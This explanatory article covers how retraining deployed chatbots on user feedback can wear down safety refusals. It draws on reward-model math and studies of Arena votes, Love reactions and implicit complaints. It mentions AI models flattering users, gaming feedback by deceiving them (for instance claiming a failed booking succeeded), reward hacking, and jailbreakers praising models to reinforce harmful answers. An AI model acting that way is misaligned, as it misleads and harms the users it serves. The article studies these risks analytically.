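# Does learning from deployment feedback erode safety training in deployed language models?

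## How user feedback returns to a safety-trained model

Companies that run chatbots continue to train the underlying language models after release, partly on data from their users. Deployment feedback is any signal from real use that a company feeds back into training. It can be explicit, like a thumbs-up or an emoji reaction, or implicit, where the company infers a user's opinion of an answer from behaviour, such as replying "no, that's wrong". Whole conversations also count, since a model can learn from the text itself.

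These models have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct. Users have little reason to reward a model for refusing their requests, so a model that learns from their reactions could learn to refuse less. It could also learn to flatter, as ChatGPT did after a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Whether either happens depends on how developers use the feedback to update the model's weights.

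### Where refusals come from

A chat model starts with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, adjusting the network's weights to make the true next token more probable. Meta reports using trillions of tokens for its own models. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer or decline questions. Given a request for a poison recipe, it may produce a recipe, a forum argument or a list of similar requests.

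In supervised fine-tuning, contractors or another model write example conversations, and the network learns to reproduce the assistant's side of them. It learns to refuse at this stage, from examples in which the assistant responds to a harmful request by briefly explaining why it won't help. From this point on, researchers usually call the model a policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt, and further training shifts probability from some responses to others.

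Judging a response is quicker than writing one, so the next stage uses comparisons. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single score. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. When raters are instructed to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer, the reward model learns to score such refusals highly. Some developers train a separate reward model for safety.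 For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score alone whenever the prompt came from their safety set or that score fell below 0.15.

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high scorers more probable. Responses that come from the very version in training, as these do, are on-policy data. What the algorithm maximises is

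average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref a frozen reference model (normally the policy as it stood before this stage) and KL a measure of how far apart their response probabilities lie. This KL penalty, whose strength β the developer sets, discourages the policy from wandering off towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

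These stages store the tendency to refuse in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate module that later training could leave alone. An update unrelated to safety can therefore change that tendency.

Users contributed to training from early on. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, while contractors judged the responses using written guidelines. When a model is retrained on deployment feedback, users also judge some of the responses, but without guidelines.

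### Which conversations a company may train on

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model misclassifies this harmless question as an attempt to make poison gas and declines to answer, which is a false refusal. The user clicks the thumbs-down. The conversation can enter a training set only if the provider's terms allow it.

Developers can usually train their models on users' chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on chats by default. OpenAI still does so unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, though it excludes "Temporary Chats" and, by default, everything from business customers. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train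 on the entire conversation around it.

Google's opt-out has a similar gap. The 2026 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which was on by default for adults in March 2025, when it was still called Gemini Apps Activity. If a user turns it off and then sends feedback, Google receives the feedback and context that includes the last 24 hours of chats, and may use all of it to develop its machine-learning technologies.

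Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by October 8, 2025 whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats. Anthropic keeps the data of users who agree for five years, and the data of those who don't for 30 days. Anthropic presented this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from training only on the chats of people who had switched the setting on to training on everyone's unless they switch it off. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists two revisions in 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to this arrangement. Anthropic handles ratings separately. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation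 for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID and may train on it. Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, but it may use a conversation that they rate.

Whether Meta's users can opt out of AI training has depended on where they live and which product they use. In November 2024, only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). The following spring, Meta announced that from May 27 it would train on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with its chatbot unless they objected (Fortune, 2025). Users of Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, can also opt out, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). But the default setting permits training, and Fried noted in *Meta's new motto* (2026) that some of Muse's privacy changes do not apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook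 or Instagram.

At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can make a conversation available for training even if the user's settings would otherwise have excluded it. Nearly all of these companies' terms use the word "may", so they permit this use without confirming that it happens. King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders have "very little transparency" into what companies remove from the data or do with it afterwards. The process described below is therefore general, and any one company may skip or add a step.

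### From log to release

With permission in place, the company stores the conversation about cleaning products with the prompt, the refusal, any earlier turns, the thumbs-down and the version of the model that wrote the response. It then filters the data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets, Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data, and Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content. Filtering can unintentionally affect safety. If a company discards every conversation on a dangerous subject, it removes correct refusals along with harmful answers.

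Human reviewers may then label the remaining data. Google says its reviewers judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who read the bleach and ammonia example would see that the refusal was a mistake and could write the answer the user needed. If no one reads it, only the thumbs-down remains, and it looks the same as a thumbs-down on a refusal to help someone poison a neighbour with gas.

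The developer then trains a candidate model on the pooled data and tests it on fixed sets of prompts. Often an A/B test follows, in which randomly chosen users get the candidate while others keep the current model. If the results satisfy the developer, it releases the candidate, and users' conversations with that model go into the next log. Each round of collecting data, training and releasing is a retraining cycle. The cycles need not be distinct. Meta, for example, describes collecting data and adding it to training on a "rolling, ongoing basis".

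### Reward, imitation and selection

The training step in the middle of that cycle can use the conversation in three ways, and they carry different risks.

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In the simplest version, the developer lowers the probability of a response that got a thumbs-down. In a more ambitious version, the developer trains a user-signal reward model, which predicts how users will react to a response, and runs reinforcement learning against its predictions. Researchers at Meta did this with heart-shaped "Love" reactions. The reward model also scores responses to prompts that no user ever rated, so any error it learned about refusals from a few thousand clicks affects those scores too.

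Or the conversation can serve as an example to imitate, through another round of supervised fine-tuning. Here the thumb only decides what gets in. A response with a thumbs-up joins the training set, one with a thumbs-down stays out, and nothing pushes against the rejected response directly. The danger is omission. If refusals rarely earn a thumbs-up, a training set of liked responses contains hardly any, and the model gets a great deal of practice in complying and almost none in declining. (A reviewer's rewritten answer takes this route as well.)

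Feedback can also guide the choice of other training data, so the user's own words need not enter the training set. A developer who notices many thumbs-down ratings on answers about household chemicals might commission a hundred new examples on that subject. Whether this makes the model more permissive or more restrictive depends on what the new examples contain.

A fourth use of user data is to train the separate classifiers that providers run to scan conversations for harmful content. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, and it told users in 2025 that their data would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". This can make a product more permissive without changing what the chat model itself refuses.

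### Paired preferences and single thumbs

How much a model can learn from a rating depends on the rating's form. In a paired preference, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Features of the prompt, such as a dull topic or an irritable user, affect how the rater judges both responses, so they have little effect on which one the rater picks.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this. They began with the reinforcement-learning objective given above, whose best possible policy has a known formula: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, the formula gives

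reward = β × log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and in a comparison between two responses to one prompt the last term cancels. The developer can therefore drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train the policy on the pairs. In plain words, DPO makes the chosen response more probable than it was under the reference model, relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

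Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so their ratings don't compare pairs of responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), needs only a response and a mark of good or bad. It computes the same log ratio as DPO and compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Training pushes the ratio above that point for good responses and below it for bad ones. This effect fades when the ratio is far from the point in either direction, an idea drawn from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people perceive gains and losses. Weighting good and bad examples separately helps when one kind heavily outnumbers the other. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed methods that train on pairs.

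Despite that result, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is less informative than a comparison. A rater who sees two refusals of the same harmful request, one curt and one courteous, can mark the better one, and the model learns how to refuse. A thumbs rating covers only one response, so it doesn't hold the request constant. If users whose harmful requests are refused tend to click thumbs-down, refusals will get negative ratings however well the model words them, and training with KTO will make refusals less likely.

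### Four things "erosion" could mean

A drop in refusals after retraining is an obvious but ambiguous sign of trouble. The worrying case is lost refusals, where the model now helps with harmful requests that it used to decline. Evaluators can measure this by comparing the model's violation rate on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the update. The violation rate is the share of test prompts on which a model gives a response its safety rules forbid.

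One welcome effect of user feedback would be fewer false refusals, where a model declines harmless requests. Measuring this requires harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, has 250 of them, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Some invented figures show why an overall refusal rate cannot tell these two apart. Each model below faces 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

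| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Refusals among all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 150 | 56.5% |
| After update A | 20 | 50 | 51.5% |
| After update B | 120 | 150 | 51.5% |

The refusal rate falls by five points under both updates, but Update A is a plain improvement, while Update B answers six times as many harmful requests as the original model. The violation rate separates them, but it doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero.

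Neither rate measures sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. A sycophantic model may refuse every request for help making a weapon and still praise a ruinous business plan. Testers look for sycophancy by asking a question neutrally, then again with the user's opinion included, and counting how often the answer shifts towards that opinion. They also dispute correct answers and count how often the model abandons them.

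A model can also learn feedback gaming, a form of manipulation in which it obtains positive feedback by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it, for instance by claiming to have completed a booking that failed. Tests made up of single questions detect this poorly, because the behaviour may take several turns to unfold and may depend on who is asking. A better test uses extended conversations, usually with simulated users, some of them easier to influence than others, and a judge informed of what actually happened. It also needs separate results for each kind of user, because a model that deceives only the few people on whom deception works will have a low average rate of deception and a high thumbs-up rate.

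## What user ratings say about refusals and flattery

Companies publish little about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they collect. The best public evidence on how users judge refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one of them or declare a tie. Unlike a thumbs rating, a vote there compares two answers, and many visitors are enthusiasts who come to test the models. But they judge without guidelines, as ChatGPT users do when they rate an answer.

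### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all single exchanges. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to find refusals, which matched the hand labels on 88% of held-out examples. The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, where the model lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price. It treats disclaimers, where the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task, as a separate category.

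Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. After Pasch controlled for length, similarity to the prompt and the models involved, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21. Controlling for length matters because refusals tend to be short and voters prefer longer answers.

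Pasch suggests that users see a technical refusal as a limitation of the model and an ethical one as a judgement on them. That is plausible, but users don't give reasons for their votes, and another possible explanation is the quality of the competing answer. If one model can't look up the gold price, the other model's answer may be worthless too, but if one declines to write a crude joke, the other may have written it.

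Voters took the request into account, but only slightly. Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence and hate speech, on the prompts behind the ethical refusals, and it flagged 30% of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Even for flagged prompts, a refusal lost about four times as often as it won. Some of the difference between flagged and unflagged prompts may arise because the opposing model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and two refusals can easily end in a tie.

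Changes in wording helped more. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate by 9 points. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, far more often than outright refusals did.

### Other raters

Human raters do not always dislike refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses in seven datasets, then estimated how each difference related to the rater's choice. In the Arena data, refusing the request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, the strongest preference they found there. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from hired annotators, going along with a violent or illegal request was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. A developer who pools the two datasets may therefore be training on contradictory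 signals.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Arena votes do not clearly favour less harmful answers, unlike the other human feedback it compares. *EvalTree* (2025) looks only at Arena comparisons in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one response as toxic. Voters chose the flagged response 51% of the time and the other one, often a refusal, 28% of the time. The rest were ties.

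Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these models rate refusals differently from human users. In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena responses.

| Share of comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Technical refusals | 16% | 27% | 24% |
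| Ethical refusals | 8% | 31% | 27% |

The AI judges declared fewer ties, which raises all win rates, but the win rate for ethical refusals rose by far the most. Pasch attributes this larger gain to the judges' safety training. Whatever the cause, a developer who replaces an AI judge with users changes how strongly training favours refusals, even if the prompts and responses stay the same.

### Refusing people with bad intentions

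An Arena vote does not record why someone asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants innocent-looking requests and a benign or malicious reason for making them. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance.

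Participants preferred full compliance whatever their motive. Those with a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than those with a benign one, so correct refusals got lower ratings than false ones. This seems to conflict with the milder penalty for refusing flagged prompts in the Arena, but the two studies deal with different kinds of request. The moderation tool flags harm that is visible in the text, so voters can see the reason for a refusal. In the experiment, only the motive was harmful. The participants were also playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how consistently they did so.

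When a model did not comply, users responded best if it offered general information without usable detail, which cut the negative reaction by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Yet when Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge, the models often scored this response lowest.

### What users do after a refusal

Most users never rate a response with a thumbs up or down, so a company may look at whether they keep talking. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether users keep talking, using two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the team behind Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs.

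Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing users who had sent a model nearly identical prompts and checking whether they sent another message. Refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, and had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

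A company that skipped this adjustment could badly overestimate how much refusals drive users away. Users of Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses.

Users also sometimes continue a conversation to pursue a request the model refused. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, people retried or escalated the refused request in 78% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal. A system that rewarded longer conversations would reward the refusal for prompting these messages.

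### The preference for agreement

Users dislike refusals and are sometimes pleased by answers that shouldn't please them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers, which contain invented information, than with refusals. Explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but these participants' average satisfaction across all responses was still slightly below that of participants who saw no refusals.

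In 2023, Sharma and colleagues linked training on human preferences to sycophancy, or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models flatter and how people respond in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

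Those models, including GPT-4o, are no longer the newest, but the experiments on people matter more here. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects were larger, and it made no difference whether the answer sounded warm or neutral.

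Across all three experiments (2,405 participants in total), people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The developer would therefore receive a thumbs-up and a returning user, but no rating from the other person in the quarrel.

### Feedback inside conversations

Users also comment on answers in their later messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this implicit feedback in the LMSYS and WildChat logs. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in the LMSYS sample and 30 of 34 in the WildChat sample, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. However, the definition covers rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as well as complaints,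 so a user who asks for labels on a chart's axis has given negative feedback.

In larger samples from the same logs, refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before negative feedback than before positive feedback or in random turns. In Arena votes, by contrast, users penalize refusals heavily. One possible reason for the difference is that some users leave after a refusal, as Kireyev found, instead of writing a complaint.

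The praise is more worrying for safety. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both logs. Liu and colleagues read through examples and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model (get around its safety training) and praised it to encourage further harmful answers. A developer who treats all praise as a sign of quality would reinforce the jailbroken responses.

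Training on the feedback gave mixed results even for ordinary helpfulness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. They first used KTO to make praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Mistral improved at least slightly on both of their benchmarks. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback.

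Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of users' complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised responses to address the complaints, and trained the small models to imitate the rewrites. As a control, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints. Including the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.68 with LMSYS data and from 6.38 to 6.86 with WildChat data. It lowered both models' scores on WildBench, where Mistral's score with WildChat data fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

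Noisy labels may also have contributed. Measured against the dense annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its detections were correct. Neither benchmark measures refusals of harmful requests, so these results don't show how the training affected safety.

### When the complaint is right

User ratings seem to threaten refusals, but many refusals deserve a thumbs-down. In Pasch's study, the moderation tool left unflagged 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so a missing flag doesn't prove that a request was harmless, but many of these refusals were probably mistakes.

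Safety training can cause models to refuse harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety-training set and removed only the harmful part. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After the researchers fine-tuned it to refuse the harmful originals, it refused all of the harmless versions too. It had learned to associate refusal with the filing cabinet as well as the theft. Mixing harmless examples into the training lowered the rate only to 71%. Commercial models refuse harmless requests far less often, but when they do, user complaints can help developers find the mistake.

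Complaints about correct refusals look the same as complaints about false ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 refusals, 800 false and 200 correct, and users are slightly more annoyed by the correct ones. The figures are invented, but the difference in annoyance is in line with Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

| Invented example | Refusals | Thumbs-down rate | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 800 | 10% | 80 |
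| Correct refusals | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| All refusals | 1,000 | 10.4% | 104 |

Of the 104 refusals that users gave a thumbs-down, 80 (77%) were false. Across all refusals, 80% were false, so a refusal with a thumbs-down was slightly less likely to be a mistake than one picked at random. Most of the complaints were deserved because the model wrongly refused so often, not because users complained selectively.

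Suppose a developer trains a reward model on these clicks, and it learns to recognise refusals but not to distinguish correct ones from false ones. It will predict a thumbs-down rate of 10.4% for every refusal. If users give a thumbs-down to only 4% of answers that comply, complying will earn a higher reward than either kind of refusal. Reinforcement learning would then remove the false refusals, as most of the complaining users wanted, but it would also remove the correct ones.

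A reward model that could better distinguish correct refusals from false ones would not fix this. With enough data, it would learn that users dislike 12% of correct refusals and 10% of false ones, and penalise the correct ones more. Users may instead dislike false refusals more, as the Arena votes on flagged prompts suggest. But even if they disliked only 6% of correct refusals, that would still be higher than the 4% rate for compliance. To keep the correct refusals, the developer needs a separate judgement of whether each request was harmful, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't provide.

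## Adding user approval to the reward

A second reward model, trained on safety labels, can assess harm, which thumbs and hearts don't measure. If users would like an answer that the safety rules forbid, the approval reward is higher for complying and the safety reward is higher for refusing. The way the developer combines the two rewards determines which response scores higher overall. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, limits how far training then moves the model's behaviour.

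### How much reward it takes to undo a refusal

For each prompt, the formula behind DPO gives the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

π(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where β is the penalty's strength and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation. Moving a little probability from one response to another gains the difference in reward but changes the penalty. At the best policy no such move helps, so reward − β × log(π / π_ref) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the formula.

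Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, and every compliant answer gets a reward 2β higher than every refusal. This multiplies the odds of complying by e², or about 7.4, from 2:98 to roughly 15:98, so compliance rises from 2% to about 13%. An advantage of 4β multiplies the odds by about 55 and raises compliance to about 53%. The last column below shows the same calculation for a request that the reference model almost never answers.

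| Reward advantage of complying | Compliance, starting from 2% | Compliance, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| −1β (refusing earns more) | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2β | 13% | 0.7% |
| 4β | 53% | 5% |
| 6β | 89% | 29% |

Thorough safety training therefore delays this erosion. The refusals most at risk are those the model already makes inconsistently. If it answers a request half the time, an advantage of only 2β for answering raises that rate to 88%.

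Compliant answers do not all earn the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for any behaviour that a response either has or lacks. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies equally to compliance. How much training changes the rate of a behaviour depends on the average of exp(reward/β) within each group of responses, which gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that one compliant answer in ten beats a refusal by 4β and the other nine score slightly below a refusal, so that complying and refusing earn the same on average. Compliance would still rise from 2% to about 11%, because training would favour the one kind of harmful answer that users rate far above a refusal. A developer who compares only average rewards would miss this.

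*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms only approximate the formula. Developers also often stop training early. The percentages show where a reward pushes the model, but a real run may move it only part of the way there.

### Mixing rewards by weight

The obvious way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. On a harmful request, training then favours complying if the weighted approval gained exceeds the weighted safety score lost. If complying gains 2β in approval and loses 3β in safety, the net advantage is −β, and compliance falls from 2% to 0.7%. If the developer multiplies the approval weight by 2.5, complying gains 5β in approval, the net advantage becomes 2β, and compliance rises to 13% instead.

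Compliance also reaches 13% at the original weights if the safety model fails to detect the harm, because complying then gains 2β and loses nothing. A safety reward can protect a refusal only if the safety model detects the reason for it, while an approval reward affects every response it scores.

A single set of reward weights also has to serve very different prompts. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may work well for safe requests but lead to risky answers in dangerous situations. Another problem is that some rewards are easier to raise than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum that gave fewer correct answers even as its scores for grounding answers in sources, saving cost and avoiding redundant steps improved. Its training score looked healthy throughout.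 *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fixed weights can steer training towards the easier reward even when each reward is sound by itself. For a chatbot, a cheerful tone is probably easier to learn than good judgement about borderline requests.

Xu and colleagues at Meta proposed dividing the prompts by task instead. Each task gets its own reward model, training settings, and judges that check responses against fixed requirements. Several of them later adapted the framework to train a model on its users' approval.

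### Meta's Love-reaction experiment

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it was associated with users coming back. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings.

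They trained a user-signal reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a response would get a heart. It was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on one million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled responses that had received one until those made up 10% of the training set.

P[Love] predicted Love reactions well. Given one response with a Love reaction and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained for Love reactions, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions Meta had seen in A/B tests. But P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it gave many of its highest scores to emotional, encouraging messages and farewells.

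In a side experiment, the team tested how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from single ratings instead of pairs. From each pair of responses in a public dataset, they kept one at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained in the usual way. This is encouraging, but the random choice made good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt. In real traffic the prompt affects the label, since replies to a grateful goodbye tend to get hearts and a request for something forbidden mostly leads to a refusal.

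For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, all with a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and a safety weight of 0.3. The baseline had a Love weight of 0, the "moderate" version 0.1 and the "aggressive" version 0.3. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, a reward model selected the best, and the policy trained on that response, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team ran about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step.

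### Why valid refusals scored badly

Before this training, Han and colleagues noticed that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one. The team tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only marginally. They then abandoned major filtering, kept the adversarial conversations in the data, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

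They don't explain why filtering helped so little, but the labels may be the reason. Removing refusals without hearts doesn't add any with hearts. False refusals also stay in the data, worded much like correct ones. And P[Love] mostly learns to distinguish warm messages from everything else, so it would give a sober refusal a low score even if it had never seen one in training.

Counting every missing heart as a negative label makes the problem worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the user liked the response from whether the user was inclined to react at all. A positive label appears only when both are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of users like a friendly goodbye and one in 200 of those clicks the heart, while 50% accept a polite refusal and one in 5,000 of those clicks it. The two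 responses are almost equally acceptable, but the goodbye gets 30 times as many hearts.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues took datasets with explicit ratings, including one that rated the safety of responses, and hid some of the positive ratings to simulate users who stay silent. They trained one reward model that treated silence as dislike and another that estimated how likely each response was to draw a reaction. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.84 for safety after training with the first reward model and 0.93 with the second. The underlying ratings in this simulation favoured safe responses, so the gap came from the missing reactions alone. Real users who dislike being refused would add a further bias that correcting for silence cannot remove.

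Correcting labels may work better than deleting them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 examples from the WildChat logs, labeling each response based on the user's next message. They also found users complaining about correct refusals, so they had a language model review the complaints and corrected about 572 labels, 0.3% of the data. On test pairs where refusing was right, their 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections.

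After the correction, the reward model preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of pairs where the request was harmless, down from 97.0%. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of pair still rose from about 63% to 81%, so the model became better at distinguishing them, but it also moved towards refusing in general. The fact that so few labels had this effect suggests that a reward model's treatment of refusals is easily shifted in either direction.

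Meta could have relabelled correct refusals in the same way, as if users had loved them. But then P[Love] would no longer have predicted what users do, which was its purpose.

### Harmful requests in ordinary traffic

Each of Meta's three reward models had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored responses to adversarial prompts, and P[Love] scored responses to prompts from real users. Han and colleagues had found safety and Love to be negatively correlated, and keeping the prompts separate avoids a direct conflict between them. On an adversarial prompt, a harmful response can't make up for a low safety score with a high P[Love] score.

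This arrangement leaves a gap because real users sometimes make harmful requests. If one of these is among the Love prompts, P[Love] alone determines the winning response. Suppose the policy refuses the request 98% of the time and P[Love] ranks any compliant answer above any refusal. The chance that at least one of four responses complies is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, so the policy would train on a harmful answer at about four times its original 2% compliance rate. If it learned to comply exactly as often as its training examples do and the process repeated, compliance would reach 28% in the second round and 73% in the third.

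That is a worst case, because P[Love] only "sometimes" penalised valid refusals, the KL penalty slows such drift, and the same weights are also trained on the adversarial prompts. That training may well carry over to ordinary conversations. But the policy could also learn to refuse a request when the prompt looks like an attack and comply with the same request in a friendly chat.

Meta's earlier method for Llama 2 avoided this gap by replacing the helpfulness score with the safety score on any prompt where the safety score was low enough. This also protected refusals in ordinary conversations, provided the safety model detected the harm.

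### Whether safety held

Han and colleagues tested the three versions on fixed prompt sets and in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

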